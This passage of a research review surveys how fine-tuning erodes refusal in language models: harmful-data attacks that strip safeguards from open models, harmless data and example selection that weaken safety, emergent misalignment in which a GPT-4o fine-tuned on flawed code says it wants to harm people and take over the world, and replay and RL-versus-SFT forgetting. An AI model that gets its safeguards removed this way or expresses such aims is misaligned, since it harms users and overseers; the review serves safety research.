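| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | LoRA | 91–93% | 0% | 6–9% | 87–96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 92–96% | 0% | 4–5% | 94–98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | LoRA | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% |
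| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | LoRA | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0% | 89–94% |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | LoRA | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0% | 89–95% |

Llama 2, the oldest model, was the only one that kept more than a trace of refusal in any run. Its results varied widely between seeds, so this could be chance, but it was also the slowest of the three models to lose its refusal behaviour in the runs by Hu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues left out Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because it refused only 16 to 18% of the AdvBench prompts before fine-tuning.

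Larger models do not resist these attacks much better either. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 trials for the settings that did the most damage while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that damaged it most. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-weight versions. Larger models may score higher partly because they write better answers, whether or not they refuse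 less.

Without the limit on lost ability, the settings that maximised Qwen3-8B's harm score also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of its ability to help with them.

Hossain and colleagues searched for the worst case, so their results show that refusal can be removed, but not how fast. A weaker attack, of at most 64 steps with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, gives some indication of how much harmful training is needed. It brought Qwen3-8B to 0.56 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.39. Booster, a defence that changes the safety training so that later harmful updates do less damage, held Qwen3-8B to 0.07 under this attack once the researchers had tuned it for the purpose. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned this way kept any model below 0.82.

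Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that the designers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training or more, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred steps.

On this evidence, newer open models do not resist harmful fine-tuning for longer than Llama 2 did. This comparison relies mainly on the number of examples, because the newer studies do not give a step-by-step curve on the same test, and it includes no models released in 2026. Reinforcement learning can also remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI used it to bring refusals close to zero in its open gpt-oss model, which it had trained extensively to refuse.

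It is harder to tell whether ten openly harmful examples would still work on commercial services. The GPT-3.5 result dates from 2023, and later tests of OpenAI's service used different data. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on general instructions, and the GPT-4o experiment described below used flawed code.

A fine-tuned model may open with a refusal and then comply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful code and gave it 110 harmful requests. On 68 of them, the model had a 60 to 90% probability of opening with a refusal, but it produced harmful content on 52 of those 68. In the group with a probability of 30 to 60%, nine of ten answers opened with a refusal and then complied. Matching refusal phrases only at the start of an answer would count these as refusals, so a forgetting curve based on that method would fall too late.

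### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on flawed examples of one narrow task can also make it misbehave across unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks whose example answers contained security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model said it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world.

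This failure differs from the loss of refusal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment through OpenAI's service and compared the result with a copy trained on secure code. On a test of deception, the model trained on flawed code had an accuracy of 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the control. The two models refused 98.1% and 99.0% of harmful requests, so a study that measured only refusal would have found almost nothing wrong.

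Schreiber and Goldstein then looked for when emergent misalignment begins. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 coding examples for one epoch, about 40 steps, and saved a checkpoint every five steps. (The steps in their main results are multiples of four, so the spacing may have differed slightly.) Each model had a control trained on secure code, and nearly all had two seeds. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should", three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

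Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned on both seeds, and three others on one seed. For each of these seven runs, the researchers found the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from its control and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seeds affected | Last safe step, of 40 | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
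| DeepSeek-V3.1 | both | 8 and 8 | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | both | 24 and 12 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | one | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | one | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | one | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Stopping at the safe checkpoint would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task in five of the seven runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment mostly comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task.

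The rule for picking a safe checkpoint makes this result look stronger than it is. A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the control was not statistically significant, which does not show that there was no difference. The rule also selected the latest checkpoint that passed, so one lucky result late in a run would make misalignment seem to start later than it did. There were also only seven runs, and results for the same model could vary a lot between seeds. Qwen3-235B, for example, was safe until step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

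OpenAI's service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This reduced the gap in alignment score between the flawed-code and secure-code models by 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Among the 13 models, larger ones tended to become more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), though most of that correlation comes from the few models above 200 billion weights.

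Stopping early did not work when the training data were closer to what the test measured. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the unfinished sentences, several of which concern harm and human safety. Misalignment appeared after 38.6% of training progress on average, and no run could be stopped early enough to avoid it while keeping 90% of task performance. In the extreme case, where models are fine-tuned on harmful requests with compliant answers, the task is to stop refusing, so there is no checkpoint at which the model has learned the task and still refuses.

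## Supervised fine-tuning on harmless data

Harmless training data usually erode refusal more slowly than harmful data, and the damage varies much more from one run to the next. Qi and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 with the same two models, 330 harmful instructions and GPT-4 judge as in their harmful-data runs. They fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, and also fine-tuned Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images.

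| Harmful-response rate, before → after | Alpaca | Dolly | LLaVA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% | not tested |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system prompt. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so at 128 examples per step, one epoch took Llama 2 about 400 steps, whereas six steps on harmful examples had raised the same model's rate to 87.9%.

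Harmful answers increased most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and on every harmless data set. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining text may have been uneven.

### Training curves on mathematics

The runs above were tested only at the start and end of training. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) tested four models repeatedly during fine-tuning on GSM8K (school word problems) and on MATH (harder competition problems). Each run used 7,168 examples, and the learning rate peaked at $2\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. At each test the model responded to harmful requests from four public sets, and the WildGuard classifier flagged the unsafe answers. The table gives the average harmful-response rate over the four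 sets, and the figures after training are means of three runs.

| Model | Before | After GSM8K | After MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (SFT version) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.7% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 37.3% | 50.6% | 43.8% |

The rate rose for every model on both tasks, and also on three multiple-choice tasks covering sentence completion, pronouns and medicine. The increases are hard to compare because Mistral rarely refused harmful requests even before fine-tuning, while OLMo 2's rate roughly doubled but stayed near zero. Llama Guard 3 also put Mistral's starting rate at only 23.6%, and the gap between the two classifiers' figures is as large as Mistral's whole increase on GSM8K.

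Most of the change in the rate of harmful answers came on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised ones. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 41.5% of these requests, but to fewer than 1% of those in two of the other sets. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on GSM8K, its WildJailbreak rate rose from 10.5% at the start to 21.5% at step 3,000 and 22.9% at step 7,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the rise came in the first half of the run. These "steps" probably count examples rather than weight updates, since the whole run had 7,168 examples. The rates for the other three models also rose clearly during training. OLMo 2's rate on the same test set went from 1.5% to 2.9%.

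Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a different pattern, in which safety declined slowly and then quickly in most runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples for ten epochs (6,250 steps) and scored its answers to harmful questions with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. The score fell from about 5 to 4 early in training and then dropped below 1. Llama 2 followed the same pattern on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama 3.1 did so on Dolly, but its score fell fairly evenly on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues attribute the late drop to the weights leaving a region where small changes have little effect on the model, an explanation that a later section covers alongside the internal measurements.

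The difference between the two shapes may come from the test prompts. Llama 3 already answered a tenth of the WildJailbreak requests before fine-tuning, so it was probably close to answering many others, and a small drift would have been enough to make it answer those early in training. Wang and colleagues used plain harmful questions, which an aligned model is further from answering. The rate of harmful answers can also level off once the model is answering most of the prompts it was close to answering, even if it keeps drifting.

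### Learning rate, batch size and length of training

The same data can weaken a model's safety behaviour by very different amounts depending on the training settings. Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama 2 with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ instead of $2\times10^{-5}$ and with batch sizes of 64, 32 and 16. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. The researchers suggest this is because larger, less stable updates push the model further from its safety training.

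Batch size is confounded with the number of updates in this experiment, though. One epoch of Alpaca takes about 400 steps at a batch size of 128 and about 3,250 at 16. The small-batch run therefore makes about eight times as many updates at the same learning rate, which would probably move the weights further even if noisy gradients did no harm.

Longer training also does more damage in most cases. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which started with a safety score of about 5, on Alpaca for ten epochs. The score fell to 3.8 with 3,000 examples (3,750 steps) and to −0.3 with 50,000 examples (62,500 steps). Qi and colleagues, however, found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not steadily raise the harmful-response rate. Their likely explanation is overfitting, which makes the model worse at everything, including giving useful harmful answers. A study that counted refusals might have found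 a continued decline.

### Similarity to the safety data

How much refusal a model loses may also depend on how closely the new data resemble the data that taught it to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by keeping the new task fixed and changing the safety training. They trained the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to follow instructions, using data that included either 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They drew these examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts answered by Llama-2-7B-Chat.

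For each new task, they built three versions of the safety set, containing the examples most similar to the task, the least similar, or a random selection. To compare two examples, they ran both through a model without safety training and computed the cosine similarity between its internal activations at the last token of each answer.

All three versions of the model trained on 5,000 safety examples began with a harmful-response rate of about 7%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate to 44.7% for the version whose safety data was most similar to the new task, 41.3% for the version with randomly chosen safety data and 39.7% for the version with the least similar data. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries, the rates were 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7% respectively. Hsiung and colleagues predicted this ranking because they think safety training on a narrow range of text close to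 the new task is easier to overwrite.

The effect is small and does not always appear. With 1,000 safety examples, the random version did worst on Alpaca, at 56.3%, against 48.3% for the most similar version. When the new data were openly harmful, the least similar version with 5,000 examples did slightly worse than the other two. Among the runs on harmless data with no safety examples mixed in, the largest gap is 10.3 points, for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 fine-tuned on SAMSum, where the most similar version ended at 80.3% and the least similar at 70.0%. Those two models were already at 16.7% and 10.3% before the new task, so fine-tuning widened the gap by only about four points. The main results are also given without the spread across seeds, which makes gaps this small hard to trust.

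The amount of safety data had a clearer effect on how often the model gave harmful answers after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all 7,774 safety examples gave harmful answers to 32.3% of requests, fewer than any version trained on 5,000 or 1,000.

### Which examples do the most damage

A data set can be harmless as a whole and still contain a few examples that account for much of the loss. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for such examples by asking which ones would train the model in the same direction as harmful examples do. Suppose the model takes one training step on a candidate example $z$. To a first approximation, the loss on a harmful example $z'$ then falls by

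$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\big\rangle$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If the two gradients point the same way, learning $z$ also makes the harmful answer more likely.

He and colleagues averaged the gradients of ten harmful examples to get $g_{\text{harm}}$ and the gradients of refusals to the same ten requests to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. Each candidate's score was $\langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$, computed over the first ten tokens of its answer. Without the subtraction, the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as the 100 highest-scoring ones. They also tried a method that needs less compute, which picks the examples whose internal activations are most similar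 to those of the harmful examples.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 examples at a time, for five epochs of five steps each, with five random seeds. A GPT-3.5 judge then rated the model's answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

| The 100 training examples | Harmful-response rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| The same examples, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
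| Random Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Random Alpaca examples that ask for calculations | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 5.5 |
| Most similar activations | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% | 3.0 |

The selected examples weakened safety as much as openly harmful ones. Many of them were lists or calculations, so He and colleagues ran the tests in the middle rows. The most informative test rewrote random answers as lists. This changed only their form, not their subject matter, yet the rate rose fourfold. A possible reason is that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, and a model that learns to open with "1." is less likely to open with "I'm sorry". This would also explain why ordinary mathematics training can be riskier than its content suggests.

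He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 random GSM8K problems, after which its harmful-response rate was 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. After fine-tuning on the 100 problems with the lowest gradient scores, the rate was only 19.4%. The researchers point out that accuracy on GSM8K was similar in the two cases, at 21.0% and 19.2%. But the model had scored 18.4% before training, so it learned little from either set, and the second set may have led to fewer harmful responses because the model learned less from it.

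Scores computed on Llama 2 carry over to some other models. Fine-tuning on the examples selected by activations raised Llama-3-8B's harmful-response rate to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. Wang and colleagues found the method less reliable on newer models. They ranked all the examples in a data set by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from the top to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. If the ranking is good, the harmful-response rate should fall from each group to the next. They tested He and colleagues' gradient scores on Qwen3-8B with the Dolly data set. From the highest-scored group to the lowest, the rates were 3.5%, 28.9%, 38.7%, 22.4% and 15.6%, so the examples with the highest scores did the least harm.

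Wang and colleagues propose an alternative that uses two reference directions in the space of weights, one obtained by training the model on harmful answers and the other by training it with DPO to prefer safe ones. An example's risk score is how far a single training step on it moves the weights in the harmful direction, minus how far the step moves them in the safe direction. On the same model and data, this ranking gave rates of 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rate fell steadily in 10 of 12 combinations of model, data set and harmful direction. Rankings computed on Qwen3-8B also worked on the 32-billion-weight version, where the rate went from 28.9% to 2.0%. Wang and colleagues were testing their own method, but a difference of nearly 70 points between two sets of 1,000 "harmless" examples is far larger than the variation between seeds.

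Wang and colleagues also ranked the examples with an ordinary reward model that scores text for safety. The 1,000 examples it scored as least safe also did great damage, taking Qwen3-8B to 59.8% on Dolly and 50.7% on Alpaca. Some examples in these popular instruction sets may therefore have borderline content, and some of the fine-tuning that researchers call harmless could be mildly harmful. Mathematics data avoid this problem. In October 2026 researchers drew attention to harmless prompts that the aligned model at first refuses. Fine-tuning on any helpful answer to such a prompt trains the model directly against refusal.

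### Different training objectives

SFT is one of several ways to teach a model from a fixed data set. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six of them on the same tasks, with the same learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested:

- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.
- SFT with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.
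- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" in front of each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to being asked for it.

The researchers measured training by the number of tokens the model had seen. At about 200 tokens per GSM8K example and two examples per step, 25,000 tokens is roughly 60 steps and 400,000 is roughly 1,000. They took harmful requests from StrongREJECT and applied five kinds of jailbreak to each, such as a role-play or a translation into Zulu.

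At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives had similar harmful-response rates. The rates diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, having risen the most for SFT and DPO and the least for ORPO. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the rate after 800,000 tokens was 8.7% for ORPO and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. Four other models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, showed a similar pattern, in which results clustered by model at 25,000 tokens but had begun to cluster by objective by 400,000.

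This late divergence fits the slow start that Wang and colleagues saw in plain SFT, but the ranking of objectives is less well supported than it seems. Averaged over all token budgets on GSM8K, ORPO had the lowest rate of the six objectives at 6.8%, SFT was second lowest at 8.5%, and SFT with the KL penalty was highest at 11.5%. On legal and cybersecurity questions, all six rates were between 11.2% and 12.4%, with intervals of nearly two percentage points either way.

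The objectives also learned from different information. DPO and ORPO need rejected answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among them, so these two methods received some safety training that SFT did not. That could explain ORPO's advantage, although DPO received the same kind of training and did about as badly as SFT. ORPO also learned the task more slowly. After 800,000 tokens it solved 60.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, and a model that learns less of the task would be expected to lose less of its safety behaviour. Inoculation prompting is the more interesting result because it lowered the rate at large budgets while matching SFT's accuracy.

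### Safety first or capability first

Safety training normally comes before the customer's fine-tuning, so refusal may disappear because it was learned first. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* by training in both orders. They paired three capability tasks (school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions) with three safety tasks. In ToxiGen the model labels statements as toxic or not, in BBQ it answers questions written to expose social bias, and in SaFeRDialogues it responds gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark. They started with the pretrained 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and trained it on each task for 100 steps with 2,261 examples. They measured forgetting as the drop in the model's accuracy on the first task after it learned the second.

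| Capability task | Safety task | Capability forgotten when learned first | Safety forgotten when learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC) | ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Science (ARC) | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| Science (ARC) | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Common sense (CQA) | ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| Common sense (CQA) | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| Common sense (CQA) | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Common sense (CQA2) | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
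| Common sense (CQA2) | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| Common sense (CQA2) | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

In all nine pairs, the model forgot the safety task more than the capability task. Averaged over the pairs and three seeds, its score fell by 18 percentage points on the safety task and 4 on the capability task, so task order alone cannot explain the loss of safety behaviour. Ung and colleagues link the difference to the shape of the loss function around the trained weights, which is discussed in the theory section.

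The comparison is not quite even, because accuracy had more room to fall on some tasks than on others. CQA2 consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets about half of them right, and training brought Llama 2 only to about 61%. After ToxiGen its accuracy was 51.8%, so it had lost nearly everything it had gained. BBQ accuracy started near 98% and could fall much further. The capability tasks also draw on knowledge from pretraining, which 100 steps on another task would hardly touch, while the safety tasks depend more on what the model learned in 100 steps of training on each. The result would then be about recently learned behaviour in general rather than safety in particular. Refusal in a chat model is also recently learned, but none of the three safety tasks tests it.

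Forgetting was uneven within the safety tasks too. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting for a demographic group $g$ as the forgetting on questions about that group minus the forgetting on the task as a whole:

$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_{g} = \text{Forgetting}_{g} - \text{Forgetting}$$

After training on ToxiGen and then on any of the three capability tasks, the model had lost the most on statements about Muslims, 4.8 to 10.1 points more than the average. An overall safety score can therefore look acceptable even when the loss is much larger for one group or one kind of harm, as Qi and colleagues also found with malware and fraud.

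### Replaying old safety data

If refusal disappears because the new data contain no requests that call for it, mixing in a few safety examples should preserve it. This method, called replay, is the standard way to test whether forgetting is the cause. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, and found that methods designed to reduce it, including replay, led to fewer harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning.

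OLMo 2 allows the cleanest test of the forgetting account because its developers published its safety data. Over five tasks, ordinary fine-tuning raised its average harmful-response rate from 0.60% to 0.95%. When Fang and colleagues drew a tenth of the training examples from the original safety data, the rate ended at 0.60%, where it had started. The forgetting account predicts this result, although the increase that replaying the safety data prevented was only 0.35 percentage points.

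The developers of the other three models have not published their safety data, so Fang and colleagues had each model write a substitute. They told the model it had refused a request on a subject such as theft or self-harm, asked it to repeat the request, and then collected its answer to that request. A classifier picked out the unsafe answers, and the model rewrote those as refusals. When this set made up a tenth of the training data, Llama 3's average rate was 0.58%, compared with 6.28% after ordinary fine-tuning.

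But Llama 3's rate was 3.73% before fine-tuning, and reminding a model of its earlier behaviour cannot make it refuse more than it did then. The rate was 5.91% with the model's own answers left unchanged and 4.99% with the unsafe ones removed, which reversed about half of the increase from fine-tuning. It fell to 0.58% only with the rewritten refusals, so most of the improvement came from new safety training.

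A control by Hsiung and colleagues shows more clearly that a low rate of harmful answers after replay does not by itself mean that replay preserved earlier safety training. One of their Llama 2 models had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests. After they fine-tuned it on dialogue summaries with about 3% safety examples mixed in, the rate fell to 17.7%. This model had no safety training to forget, so the examples must have taught it to refuse. The version with full safety training ended at 2.7% under the same treatment, so the earlier training still helped.

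Replay shows that a model can have both the new skill and refusal in the same weights. In most of Fang and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the new task fell by less than a point. A conflict between learning mathematics and refusing therefore cannot be the main reason models stop refusing.

The effect of mixing in safety data depends heavily on which data researchers use and how much. Fang and colleagues also tried BeaverTails, a public safety data set, after removing the answers labelled unsafe, and Llama 3's rate rose to 31.6%, five times the rate with no safety data. When they raised the share of Llama 3's own synthetic data from 10% to 30%, its WildJailbreak rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. Qi and colleagues found that adding 250 refusals to GPT-3.5's Alpaca data cut its rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and that adding 1,000 did no better.

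How quickly a model relearns is better evidence of what survived. Ung and colleagues trained a model on a safety task, then on a capability task, then on the safety task again. In the last stage, 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the original accuracy. So did five training steps with all the data available, compared with 100 steps the first time. This looks like the "savings" (faster relearning of a forgotten task) that French described in older networks. But labelling toxic statements may be quick to learn anyway, so to confirm this we would need to know how well a fresh model does after the same five steps.

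### Poor settings as an explanation

One could object to some of these results that harmless data do little harm by themselves, and that careless optimisation causes the loss of safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches made this loss worse, and Ung and colleagues found more forgetting when they raised the learning rate for the second task. He and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ on 100 examples, a short and aggressive schedule that may also explain why their results varied so much between seeds. If the objection is right, refusal would survive a properly tuned run, and forgetting would be an engineering problem with a simple solution.

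The runs by Fang and colleagues support part of this. They used a low peak learning rate, and the rises were mostly modest, at under 6 points on every task for OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Still, there was a rise in all 20 combinations of model and task, so gentle settings reduced the loss of safety without removing it. Fang and colleagues tested only one learning-rate schedule, so their runs do not show whether a gentler one reaches the same accuracy with less damage.

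Harmless data sets can also differ in how much they weaken safety behaviour when the training settings are identical. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The model gave harmful answers to 71.3% of requests after training on one group and to 2.6% after training on another.

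## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning on general abilities

Two 2025 studies, Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al., found that a model trained with reinforcement learning keeps far more of its earlier abilities than one trained with SFT. They mostly tested general abilities, such as factual knowledge, coding and following instructions. Neither shows how well refusal survives, which the next section covers, because the first did not test refusal and the second averaged two sets of safety prompts into a broader score. The studies offer the most developed explanation of why models forget at different rates under the two methods, though later work has challenged parts of it.

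### The two comparisons

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires picking the right program and giving it the right inputs. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. In the RL runs, the language model got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. SFT needs full example answers, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each mathematics problem up to 16 times and kept one correct solution, which gave them answers for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

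To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities that each method reached over dozens of runs. The RL models improved on the new task with little change in their scores on the old ones, while the SFT models reached the same new-task accuracy only by losing old abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at first, then lost them quickly as they neared high accuracy. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

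A model can score lower on a benchmark only because it now answers in the wrong format. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs. They used a similarity score that is 1 when the paragraphs relate to one another in the same way in both models' activations. Compared with the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well.

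Chen and colleagues used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the example answers for SFT. The table gives the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved on the tests it had not trained on.

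| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

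SFT and GRPO produced different gains on the trained tasks, so these comparisons do not hold task improvement equal. SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, and some of its extra forgetting may result from that. On Countdown, though, GRPO improved both models more than twice as much as SFT did, without reducing their performance elsewhere.

In a test of ordinary conversation, a judge preferred Llama 3.1's answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after SFT on Countdown puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO on the same task. The zero win rate suggests that the SFT model had more or less stopped writing normal replies, perhaps because it now treated every prompt as a puzzle. That would be a severe failure, but a different one from gradually losing knowledge.

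### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for one quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of how it was trained. This took hundreds of training runs, which would require too much compute with language models, so they used a three-layer network trained on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each digit image therefore had several correct answers, as most prompts to a language model do. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

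With about 500 runs per method, they fitted a curve of forgetting against each candidate quantity and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change between the starting and the trained network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting network to the trained one | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from the trained network to the starting one | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
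| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, as did SFT runs with two different labelling schemes, although one scheme gave a better trade-off than the other. In the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

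Shenfeld and colleagues call this relationship an empirical forgetting law. Because KL divergence is measured only on the new task's prompts, a developer could track it during fine-tuning without testing any old ability. They say they cannot explain how a shift on the new task's prompts disrupts behaviour on other prompts. In the small network, they did find that training steps with a larger KL change pointed more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

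If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels stay close to what the model already does. To test this, the researchers calculated, for each digit image, the label probabilities closest to the starting network's own that gave only correct labels, and drew the training labels from them. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of a network that RL had already trained matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting to within noise. Both tests used only the small network. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with language models, using SFT on answers that a model had written during a GRPO run. This did slightly worse than GRPO on both learning and forgetting, but much better than ordinary SFT.

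Earlier work had suggested another explanation, that RL changes only a small fraction of the weights while SFT changes nearly all of them. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates in their own runs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but stores only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, for example, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01 leaves it unchanged. RL makes many updates this small, and rounding erases them. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The number of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence that RL leaves alone the parts of a network that store old behaviour.

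### Why reinforcement learning moves the model less

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
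| Answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

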